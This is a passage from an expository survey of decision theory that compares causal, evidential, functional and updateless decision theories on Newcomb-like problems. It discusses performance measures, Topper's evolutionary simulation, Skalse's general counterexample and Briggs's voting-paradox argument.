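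Choosing policies also makes games harder. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one commits to going straight before thinking about the other, and the other predicts this, the other does best to swerve. So each has a reason to commit early, with as little thought as possible, and they may both commit and crash. AI researchers call this a commitment race. It can arise between programs even when neither acts before the other, because the outcome depends on which program takes the other's commitment as given in its reasoning.

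Dai's list also includes a case in which CDT agents do better than UDT agents. Suppose a population contains 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the twin version, the UDT agents would all get 0 if they defected, so they cooperate and average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT, because a CDT agent in this population has no reason to want to become a UDT agent. Other researchers reply that an undetected cheat always benefits among people who trust each other. Dai answers that a few UDT agents in a population of CDT agents would have no such advantage, because everyone would defect.

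UDT also depends heavily on the agent's prior, the probabilities she assigns before she observes anything. An ordinary agent can correct a bad prior as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent keeps judging policies by the original one. *In defense of open minded UDT* illustrates the danger with imaginary worlds run by lizards, who reward agents for how they would behave in worlds like ours. If her prior gives such worlds enough weight, a UDT agent may obey the lizards forever, however clear it becomes that she doesn't live in one of their worlds. A reader objected that any agent might start with a high credence in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. The essay's author replied that agents who update can deal with such hypotheses in ways that UDT agents can't.

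Nobody has a method for choosing a prior that avoids this. Dai's list doesn't mention the prior, but readers of the essay disagreed about whether a correct one exists or the choice is up to the agent. Some argued that the conflict can't be solved in general. To learn, an agent has to stop giving weight to possibilities that her evidence has ruled out, but to pay in counterfactual mugging she has to keep giving weight to one of them. The author thinks a compromise is possible if the offers are repeated, since the agent could pay some of the time and gain something in each branch. She must still either pay or refuse any single offer.

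The table lists what each theory recommends on the main problems and who disputes each recommendation. FDT and UDT share a column, on the assumption that FDT agents choose among policies.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Neither choice is ratifiable | Stay | Stay | Joyce: once deliberation settles, either choice is permissible |
| Two boxes at $1 each | Buy one, and lose $0.25 on average | Buy neither | Buy neither | Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case devastating for orthodox CDT, but a version with several sets of credences declines |
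| Paying $0.20 to cancel the sale | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Schwarz's view of sequences supports paying, and Oesterheld and Conitzer reject that defence |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain on the simple calculation, smoke given the tickle defence | Smoke | Ahmed denies that EDT abstains in realistic versions |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Evidentialists: everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house |
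| John and the red light | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay | Isaacs and Levinstein call paying irrational, but some views of self-location imply that EDT wouldn't pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Critics of UDT: the agent already knows that she has lost the toss |
| Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the bomb | MacAskill rejects FDT's verdict, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* defends it |
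| Blackmail for $1 | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Schwarz calls refusing insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares call paying irrational |

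## Ways to measure which theory does better

Many arguments about decision theories rest on how much agents win or lose. One-boxers leave richer than two-boxers, the buyer of a $1 box loses 25 cents on average, and a woman who would pay the termite blackmailer has a larger expected loss than one who wouldn't. To rank theories this way, we need a performance measure, which is a stated way of scoring them. People have proposed several, and these measures rank the theories differently even in Newcomb's problem.

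### Five measures applied to Newcomb's problem

Imagine 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, each facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The most obvious measure is how much a theory's followers win on average. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT and FDT do equally well because both theories recommend one-boxing, and they win more than followers of CDT, who take both boxes. This result is the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxing. David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, published a paper of the same name in 1981.

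Two-boxers reply that among people whose boxes had the same contents, those who took both got $1,000 more. They argue that one-boxers are richer overall only because nearly all of them had a million dollars in front of them, and their choice didn't put it there. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. Many two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is such a case.

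Their reply measures success by what the agent would have got by acting otherwise in the same situation. CDT does best on this measure. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) illustrates this with Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Friday a psychologist pays $1,000,000 into a woman's bank account if he predicts that she will refuse a thousand-dollar bill on Monday, and nothing if he predicts that she will accept it. On Monday he stops her on her way to the bank and offers her the bill. By then, refusing it adds nothing to her balance.

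But an FDT agent can use the same words and reach the opposite ranking, because she supposes that the prediction would have changed along with her choice. She concludes that a typical two-boxer would have got $1,000,000 by taking one box. So CDT ranks first only if "would have got" is understood causally, as it is in CDT.

A third measure is how much a designer would gain by building an agent that follows the theory. An engineer who accepts CDT would install a one-boxing program before the predictor's inspection and a two-boxing program after it. An engineer who accepts EDT would install the one-boxing program in both cases, because installing it is evidence that the predictor expected a one-boxing machine. After the inspection, then, this measure favors whichever theory the designer already accepts.

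Avoiding sure loss is a less neutral test than it sounds. An option is a sure loss if it turns out worse than another in every possible state of the world, and someone has to choose the states. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", one-boxing is $1,000 worse in both, so CDT does better on this test. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing is $999,000 better in the first and $1,001,000 worse in the second, so neither choice is a sure loss. Everyone agrees that this kind of argument works only when the states are independent of the act, but as Greene points out, causal decision theorists mean causal independence and evidential decision theorists mean evidential independence. If the predictor were infallible, an evidentialist could say that two-boxing is the sure loss, because two-boxers would always leave with $1,000 and one-boxers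 with $1,000,000.

The last measure is stability, meaning whether an agent who reflects on her own rule would keep it. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would want to become a one-boxer if she could, while EDT and FDT agents would keep their rules, so EDT and FDT tie for first. Once the boxes are full or empty, all three agents would keep their rules, so the theories tie.

Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, care a lot about stability. They call the rule that a CDT agent would adopt "son-of-CDT", and they find it ugly because it considers correlations with other agents that arise after the agent adopts it, but not earlier ones. Suppose a woman adopts the rule on her 20th birthday. She might then cooperate with a friend if they came to think alike the summer after, but not if they came to think alike the summer before,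 even though the two cases differ only in date. EDT is not fully stable either, since an EDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before seeing inside transparent boxes.

### Oesterheld's argument

Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the $1 box sale, argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that no agreed measure exists for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and that settling on one is probably about as hard as settling on a theory. He also thinks it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories. In Newcomb's problem, for example, scoring an act by the average winnings of the people who do it amounts to using EDT's formula. Holding the boxes fixed and asking what difference the act makes amounts to using CDT's formula, and scoring whole policies from a point before the agent has observed anything amounts to using UDT's.

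Some defenders of FDT think he makes this too complicated. They say that payoffs are the measure in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and that agents who cooperate with their copies get more. One of them proposed an experiment to settle the dispute over XOR blackmail, the termite case. Researchers would recruit people with and without termites, have them follow different theories, and see who ends up better off.

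Working through that experiment supports Oesterheld. If 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and half the houses in each group have termites, the payers lose an average of $500,500 and the refusers lose an average of $500,000, so refusing looks better. But an evidentialist advises only people who have received the letter, and among them the payers lose $1,000 each and the refusers lose $1,000,000 each. The researchers would have to decide whom to include in the average before they could name a winner, and they couldn't use data to settle that.

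Oesterheld's argument still allows a theory to be criticised by its own standard. Using CDT, the buyer in the $1 box sale expects a gain before he pays and a loss afterwards. One can see that something is odd here without a rival measure. This does not happen in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer is content with her choice before and after she makes it.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene accepts that there is more than one measure but thinks we can choose between them on principle. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a medicine, who varies the treatment, controls for everything else, and records how the patients do. In decision theory the experiments are thought experiments, and the results follow from the description of the problem. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary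 the theory the agent uses, starting before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. An evidentialist can also vary the act but leave the prediction uncontrolled, and one-boxing then earns more. Greene concludes that the dispute is about what to vary rather than how to define expected utility.

He prefers to vary theories, and he calls the theories that do best in such tests "success-first". Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop someone from reaching her goals, but he finds it odd to think of her rationality as another handicap. If people are equal in those other respects, the ones who tend to do best should be the rational ones. Most contributors to *Newcomb's Problem*, the book that includes his essay, take the orthodox view that rationality applies primarily to choices, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

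Greene sets some rules for these tests. He stipulates that the agent's credences match the real chances, because in Nozick's original story she is only confident that the predictor will be right, and nothing about her winnings follows from her confidence. He also assumes that she has unlimited time and ability to calculate, and he excludes problems that reward or punish a theory by name. A demon that killed everyone who followed CDT wouldn't count against CDT, just as poisoning all the patients who received a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem is allowed because the predictor responds to the agent's choice, whichever theory produced it.

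EDT does not win under these rules. When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents usually find the larger box empty and get $1,000. In the smoking lesion case, neither Susan's choice nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so a theory that recommends abstaining only deprives her of some pleasure. A success-first theory should therefore recommend taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoking in Susan's case.

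Greene examines three earlier proposals by philosophers and finds none satisfactory. David Gauthier's agents stick to a plan if it was the best plan at some earlier time, but he doesn't say which time. Edward McClennen's agents keep the resolutions they have made, but this doesn't help someone who first hears of the prediction when she is already facing the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have bound themselves to before they had any evidence. If they judge strategies by their causal effects, they need a probability that the prediction has already happened, and it is hard to see what that probability should be without evidence. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't refer to causation or time.

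Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair dilemma, and often better. They call a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does and would do in that dilemma. Others associated with MIRI say much the same of UDT, but allow that a better theory may exist. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their claim answers the objection that no theory does best because CDT and EDT each beat the other on some problems.

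Schwarz replies that the answer varies with the meaning of "depends on". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it means causal dependence, a CDT agent can object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because her winnings depend on what is in the closed box as well as on what she does. He can vaguely see a reading that would give FDT agents higher long-run utility in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT, so it isn't independent evidence for the theory.

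It also matters when the scoring starts. Suppose a perfectly accurate predictor puts either $1 or $100 in a transparent box. If she expects an agent to leave a visible $1 behind, she puts in $100 with probability 0.99 and $1 otherwise. If she expects the agent to take it, she reverses these probabilities. Agents who leave the $1 average 0.99 × $100 = $99, and agents who take it average 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99. The policy of leaving the $1 is therefore much better if we start scoring before the predictor fills the box, but taking it is better by $1 if we start when an agent sees $1. MIRI's claim holds if we start at the earlier point, but an evidentialist regards "you see $1" and "you are about to look" as different problems, and EDT gives the best answer to each.

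Critics add that FDT wins some cases by changing who counts as the agent. They imagine a "genetic decision theory" that treats a genome as the agent, so identical twins are one agent who chooses for both bodies. Its followers would cooperate with their twins and "outperform" CDT, but nobody would take that as a reason to think of people as genomes. A difference between the cases weakens this objection. Identical twins often choose differently, so the genetic theory would make false predictions about them, whereas exact copies choose alike. But a CDT agent can also predict what her copy will do. She denies that the copy's choice is hers to make, and correct predictions can't show that she is wrong.

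Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who both work on AI safety, doubt that "winning" gives much guidance, however it is interpreted. They start with the arguments from sure loss, which show that if an agent never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse for her than another, we can describe her as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. The arguments do not show which credences she should have, or that she should calculate expected utilities at all. She could instead hold a range of credences, use a rule that only excludes some plans, and choose among the rest by caution or conscience, and still be immune to sure loss.

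Clifton and his co-author find other senses of winning no more helpful. Some learning methods provably approach the best achievable performance in the long run, but only if the agent can observe how well it did and try again as often as it likes. Many important choices can't be repeated. A good track record supports a method only if we expect the conditions that made it work to recur, and past success alone can't justify that expectation. Saying that a theory wins when it gives the answer we already find obvious, such as refusing to pay the termite blackmailer, relies on an intuition about the case rather than a measurement. They conclude that any choice between theories must rest partly on principles that we accept for their own sake.

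Greene's tests avoid some of this because he deduces their results from the problem instead of relying on a track record. But his decision to vary theories rather than acts is itself such a principle. He assumes that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, which two-boxers deny. Greene also suspects that no theory comes first in all of the tests.

### A simulated contest

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a computer simulation in which FDT agents, CDT agents and a few simple types with fixed behavior compete. None of the three games included EDT agents, so the simulation doesn't directly test how EDT would fare.

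The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third always cooperated. In each generation the program paired the agents at random 100 times. Before each game, both players received a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90% of the time. The program then copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and reassigned 0.1% to a random type. Agents with high scores were more likely to be copied, and those with low scores were more likely to be removed.

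CDT agents ignore the signal, because defecting scores more points whoever the opponent is. An FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. With these numbers, it cooperates when the signal is "FDT" and defects otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points per game, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and they also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

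The result depends on how well the agents can tell each other's type. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved like CDT agents and spread at the same rate. They began to outcompete CDT agents when the signal was right about 65% of the time. In Wei Dai's mixed population, where no agent can tell the types apart, the CDT agents do better.

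Topper also gave CDT a large majority at the start, and FDT still won, though it took longer. The paper concludes from this that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents. But while FDT agents were rare, they defected like everyone else, so they had no advantage that could make them spread. Their numbers grew because the simulation randomly reassigned agents to new types. When Topper turned off this reassignment, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. FDT agents started to cooperate and pull ahead only when the two groups were about equal in size.

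The signal also raises a fairness problem. It shows which theory an agent follows, and the FDT agents cooperate only with opponents who carry the FDT label. They defect against an unconditional cooperator whenever they recognise it, even though it would treat them as well as another FDT agent would. An agent's rewards therefore depend on the name of its theory, which violates Greene's rules. An agent with no theory at all would have scored as well as the FDT agents if it had carried their label and cooperated with others who did.

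In the second game, each of 3,000 agents faced a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes that could contain 10,000 and 1,000 points. The predictor was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 points and a CDT agent averages 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = 1,100, so FDT quickly took over. The program makes a new prediction in every round and breeds from the richest agents, so it repeatedly applies the "Why ain'cha rich?" measure. Two-boxers already agreed that one-boxers would be richer. EDT agents would have done as badly as CDT agents in this game, but as well as FDT agents with a closed box.

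In the third game, each agent picked a number from 0 to 100, trying to match two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round, the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was the correct answer. FDT eventually settled at 78% of the population and CDT at 22%. But Topper had made the CDT agents ignore each other when they estimated the average, and concedes that this makes them rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to have accurate beliefs about what other CDT agents will do. With such beliefs, both kinds of agent would have correctly guessed 20 in the first round, and neither would have gained on the other.

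### Is there a fact of the matter?

If every measure favours some theory or other, perhaps no theory is really best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for this conclusion. It likens disputes about decision theory to disputes about the best programming language rather than to disputes about the structure of benzene. The essay begins with a man who falls from the top of the Empire State Building. As he passes the fifth floor, he should float gently to the ground, according to a "Floating Decision Theory". Floating would be better than falling, but he can't choose to float. In the author's view, Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, because it asks us to treat the choice as free while assuming that the agent is predictable and so can't really choose otherwise.

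To say which choice is better, we have to imagine that something is different, and the essay lists eight ways to do so. We might imagine that a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The predictor couldn't have foreseen the miracle, so two-boxing does better. We might instead compare actual agents who choose differently, in which case one-boxing does better. We could also imagine that the miracle happens when someone builds the agent, or ask which programmers produce the most successful agents. The author argues that once we specify which question we mean, the answer follows and there is nothing left to debate.

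One reader of the essay objected that people also once had many ways of thinking about materials and no obvious way to rank them, until modern chemistry provided a far better one. Another noted that computer scientists can prove some models of computation are more powerful than others, so having a variety of models doesn't rule out ranking them. A third defended Floating Decision Theory, arguing that a theory should specify what to do with the options an agent has, and that someone who could float should do so. The essay claims only to make a strong case that there is no fact of the matter, not to prove it.

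One way to test decision theories is to describe Newcomb's problem in full detail. The statistician Radford Neal attempts this in *When to take one box, when to take two*. In his version, a participant enters an examination room, where the predictor might record anything from her height to her school grades. After the predictor fills the boxes, the participant moves to another room and can think for as long as she likes. The predictor needs only statistical patterns that make its guesses somewhat better than chance. Neal thinks it will be clear in this setting that she should take both boxes.

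Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor, by contrast, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that the simulated person might be conscious and unable to tell that she was a simulation. Suppose the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing therefore has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500, provided that she would care about the real person's winnings if she were the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both settings, although the answers differ.

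The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that the problem is underspecified, because a predictor could be right most of the time without being informative. If 99% of people take both boxes, for example, a predictor who always says "both" is right 99% of the time, but one-boxing is no evidence that the box is full. Neal replies that we should require the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

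Neal's paper supports part of the anti-realist's case. The usual version of Newcomb's problem leaves out how the predictor works, and CDT's advice depends on that, so some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different predictors. But CDT and EDT can still give opposite advice once the missing details are supplied. Suppose the predictor uses ordinary statistics and is right 60% of the time. EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, while CDT still values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing. Neal expects readers to find two-boxing obvious in such a case, but a committed evidentialist will not.

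The anti-realist argument therefore has to rest on the ambiguity of "better" rather than on missing details in the problem, and ambiguity is a weaker foundation. A question with eight readings can still have one that matters most, and Greene and his opponents both give reasons for preferring a particular reading. The essay would need to show that all such reasons fail, but it only places the burden of proof on the other side. For an engineer with a specific machine, kind of predictor and goal, the question already has one clear reading. Even if nobody can say which reading defines rational choice, we can still argue about the principles behind each one. Clifton and his co-author compare this to ethics, where people who doubt that there are moral facts still ask which principles they can accept on reflection.

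## Arguments that no decision theory can be best

Several researchers have tried to prove that no decision theory can be best. They choose a standard, such as winning at least as much as everyone else on every problem, and show that no theory can meet it. How much such a result matters depends on the standard, and some standards are hardly worth meeting.

### Punishing one theory

For any decision theory X, we can imagine a predictor who can tell how people reason and pays $1,000 to everyone except the followers of X. X's followers get nothing whatever they do, so the followers of every other theory do better. Therefore, no theory does at least as well as all its rivals on every problem.

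This argument persuades few people. The standard reply is to consider only "fair" problems, which rules out predictors who respond to how people reason rather than to what they do or would do. We can test whether a problem is fair by imagining two agents who would make the same choices through different reasoning, and checking whether the predictor treats them alike. The predictor in Newcomb's problem pays an EDT agent and an FDT agent the same amount, since both take one box. A predictor who punishes followers of EDT pays only the FDT agent.

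Supporters of the newer theories have usually limited their claims in a similar way. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which describes a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) claims only that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate his theory "on a large class of problems". The claim for FDT is bolder because it covers all fair problems.

The words "or would do" need a limit too. Suppose one predictor pays $1,000 to anyone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and another pays $1,000 to anyone who would take both. Both pay regardless of how people reason, but nobody can collect from both. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by counting only what the agent does and would do in the dilemma she is facing. But in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that the claim that FDT "does better at getting utility" is too vague to help, and implausible on any precise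 reading.

### A losing problem for any theory

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) constructs, for any decision theory X, a problem on which X loses even though the problem doesn't punish anyone for following X. An agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. Before the agent arrived, someone worked out what X permits in this problem. He left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

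| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | The best choice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, someone whose theory recommends the opposite of X gets $1,000 more. In the last row, a follower of X who takes the opaque box with probability p gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, while someone whose theory requires the transparent box always gets $1,000. A follower of X may also take the transparent box every time, but X doesn't require it, so following X doesn't guarantee that she does as well as anyone else.

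Patching X doesn't help. If we add the rule "in this problem, take the transparent box", we get a new theory, X+, and the same recipe produces a problem on which X+ loses. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior, the person filling the boxes can take the prior into account too.

In the version built for FDT, an FDT agent reasons that if FDT returned "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so she takes the transparent one and gets $1,000. A CDT agent who meets the same boxes can work out that FDT forbids the opaque box, so she takes it and gets $2,000. CDT fares worse in its own version, because it gives no consistent advice to an agent who knows what it permits. If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box contains $2,000, and CDT tells her to take it. If CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty, and CDT tells her to leave it. The man in Damascus has much the same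 problem. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which already excludes the strict view that only ratifiable choices are rational.

Skalse doesn't see an obvious principle for dismissing this problem as unfair. The agent can win, because a better box is in front of her. Her payoff depends only on which box she takes, and someone could fill the boxes without knowing who would come. Everyone faces boxes with the same contents, so she can't use the two-boxer's usual excuse that the predictor gave one-boxers better options. Whoever fills the boxes only has to compute what X permits, not predict the agent, and that computation must be possible if people are to use X at all.

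An FDT agent could object that the $2,000 was never available to her. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Carl, who takes both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and gets $1,000. When Carl considers what would have happened if he had taken one box, he leaves the prediction as it was and so imagines that a perfect predictor would have failed this once, which they think is a mistake. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to imagine an FDT agent taking the opaque box while FDT still forbids it.

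Skalse develops the related response that followers of X and of its rival Y are not really facing the same problem. This requires saying when two decision problems are equivalent, and Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Two problems are physically equivalent if they offer the same acts, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents facing them observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition.

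Followers of X and Y who meet these boxes are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but not epistemically equivalent ones if they know which theory they follow. For a follower of X, but not for a follower of Y, taking the opaque box is evidence that X permits it and therefore that the box is empty. If we may compare theories only when the agents are in the same epistemic state, then Y has not outperformed X on the same problem.

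This response would rule out comparing winnings in Newcomb's problem when each agent knows which theory she follows. An EDT agent would predict that she will take one box and infer that the opaque box is probably full, while a CDT agent would predict that she will take both and infer that it is probably empty. Because their epistemic states differ, we could no longer hold the EDT agent's larger winnings against CDT. The comparison would be legitimate only if the agents couldn't predict their own choices. This should be especially awkward for defenders of FDT, because much of the case for FDT consists of comparing winnings in Newcomb-like problems. Taken literally, the requirement that agents share an epistemic state would leave very few comparisons, because two agents who know that they are about to choose differently already disagree about what "I will take the opaque box" implies for the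 theory they follow.

X's choice could also be right even though it earns less, just as it is usually rational not to buy a lottery ticket, even one that would have won. But a lottery player doesn't know the winning number, whereas this agent has information that logically settles what is in the box. A better defence of X is that its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. But then Y's followers are surely right to take the opaque box, so what is rational depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

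So we can defend a decision theory against Skalse's argument, but the most promising defence also weakens the argument from winnings. Someone who uses Newcomb's problem against CDT has to explain why a similar comparison doesn't count against their own theory.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) contains a theorem that looks similar but shows less. Dan must choose one of n boxes, and Emma has credences about which he will choose. She is certain that a predictor knows her credences and has made the first box to which she gives a credence of 1/n or less the best one. There must be such a box, because her credences add up to 1. She therefore thinks the probability that Dan will choose a worse box than he could have is at least 1 − 1/n, or 90% with ten boxes. If Emma is predicting her own choice, she can't count on choosing well. But the same is true of any agent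 whose choices the predictor knows this well, whichever theory she follows, so the example doesn't favour a rival theory.

### Future selves as voters

Skalse's recipe produces a new problem for each theory. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs, 2010) offers a common explanation for problems philosophers already knew about. It covers CDT, EDT and benchmark theory, which Ralph Wedgwood proposed as an alternative to both. Under benchmark theory, an agent supposes that she has done an act, as in EDT, but measures how much better the outcome would be than a benchmark for her situation.

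Briggs compares a decision to an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act she might perform. They want the same things, but their credences can differ because each knows which act she performed. Like a voting rule, a decision rule combines their opinions into one choice.

In the smoking lesion case, the Susan who has smoked values smoking at −190, but she thinks abstaining would have been worth −200, because it wouldn't have removed the lesion. The Susan who has abstained values abstaining at −20 and thinks smoking would have been worth −10. Both prefer smoking by 10. Simple EDT still recommends abstaining, because it compares the smoker's −190 for smoking with the abstainer's −20 for abstaining.

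CDT averages the voters' scores, weighting each voter by the agent's credence that she will become that person. A unanimous vote therefore always wins, but the voter who has performed the act may get very little weight. The philosopher Andy Egan illustrated this in 2007 with a man called Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose such a world is worth 10 to him, his own death is worth −100, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. The Paul who has pressed the button is 90% sure he is a psychopath, so he scores pressing at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. The Paul who hasn't pressed it is only 1% sure, so he scores pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If Paul is now 95% sure he won't press the button, CDT values pressing at 0.05 × (−89) + 0.95 × 8.9,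 which is about 4. CDT therefore recommends pressing the button, while EDT and benchmark theory recommend against it.

Benchmark theory has its own bad cases. Suppose an agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C, from a predictor who is almost never wrong, and the benchmark is the average amount in the boxes.

| | If the predictor expected A or C | If the predictor expected B |
|---|---|---|
| **Box A** | $30 | $10 |
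| **Box B** | $29 | $9 |
| **Box C** | $28 | $2 |
| **Average** | $29 | $7 |

An agent who takes A probably gets $30, which is $1 above the average. One who takes C gets $28, which is $1 below it. One who takes B gets only $9, but this is $2 above the average, so benchmark theory recommends B. All three future selves would rather have taken A, which CDT and EDT both recommend. Wedgwood denies that his theory has the problems Briggs finds in it, and one could try to avoid this example by choosing a different benchmark.

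Briggs sets out two conditions that any adequate decision rule should meet, and proves that no rule can meet both. An example simpler than Briggs's proof shows how two attractive principles about future selves can conflict. The first is that a rule should rank one act above another if every future self prefers it. The second is that a rule should rank acts only by how good each looks to the self who has done it, since she is the one who will live with it. Compare Susan's situation with one in which there is no lesion and smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 2% to 20%. In both situations, the self who smokes values smoking at −190 and the self who abstains values abstaining at −20, so the second principle requires the same ranking in both. But both selves prefer smoking in the lesion case and abstaining when smoking causes cancer, so the first principle requires opposite rankings.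 No rule can therefore satisfy both principles. EDT violates the first, and CDT violates the second.

Readers of LessWrong raised several objections to Briggs's paper in a thread that shares its title, *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*. One concerned a theorem published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, which shows that no rule can combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Such a rule can exist if voters also report how strong their preferences are. The reader wondered whether Briggs's result could be avoided in the same way, since an agent's future selves have utilities as well as rankings. Another reader replied that it could not. Briggs's result relies only on the order of preferences, but it also applies to theories that use their strength. Susan's example supports this reply, because her future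 selves report exact utilities and the two principles still conflict.

Another reader objected to choosing on behalf of one's future selves, because a future self might be glad to have taken a dangerous drug. But Briggs is mainly concerned with choices that change the agent's beliefs, not her desires. The same reader complained that the theorem can't distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", which always chooses the option that CDT considers worst. This is true, but it isn't a flaw in the theorem. If both theories fail at least one condition, neither is fully adequate, but one can still be far better than the other.

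The conflict disappears when the future selves agree. By the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own desires and beliefs well enough often learns nothing more about the world from her choice. In the notation used earlier for CDT, P(K ∣ A) then equals P(K) for every act A, so EDT's formula, Σ P(K ∣ A) × u(A, K), becomes CDT's formula, Σ P(K) × u(A, K). Benchmark theory subtracts the same expected benchmark from every act, which doesn't affect their order, so all three theories rank the acts the same way. Briggs argues that most decisions are like this, so the theorem matters mainly in the unusual cases that people use to choose between theories.

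People have kept looking for a better compromise despite the theorem. *Tournament Decision Theory*, for example, proposes a theory meant to keep what is attractive about CDT while avoiding the most worrying objections to it. If Briggs is right, any such theory must violate at least one of the two conditions, though it might do so in cases where the violation bothers us less.

### Ignoring what can no longer happen

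Principles can also conflict over possibilities that an agent has already ruled out. *Splitting Decision Theories*, a LessWrong essay, suggests collecting all the problems on which two theories give different answers and using them to order the theories by how well their followers do. A reader replied that we would first have to agree on what counts as doing well. This fits Oesterheld's argument about performance measures. The reader added that people also disagree about the general principles, and that the irrelevance of impossible outcomes and reflective stability both seem desirable but contradict each other.

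The reader gave no proof, but counterfactual mugging provides one. If impossible outcomes are irrelevant, an agent's choice shouldn't depend on what would have happened in a case she knows did not occur. If her rule is reflectively stable, she never wants to replace it with another. The proof compares the original problem with a second version, in which the predictor still asks for $100 on tails but never gives her the $10,000 on heads.

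Once the coin has landed tails, the two versions differ only in what would have happened on heads. If this is irrelevant, she must pay in both or refuse in both. But before the toss, a rule of paying has an expected value of $4,950 in the first version and −$50 in the second, while refusing is worth nothing in either. She will therefore want to change her rule before the toss in the second version if she would pay in both, or in the first if she would refuse in both, so no rule can satisfy both principles.

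CDT and EDT recommend refusing in both versions, so they violate stability. UDT recommends paying only in the first, so its recommendation depends on an outcome that did not occur. The contradiction does not show which is right. Defenders of CDT such as Joyce already deny that rationality requires stability.

### The best agent for which prior?

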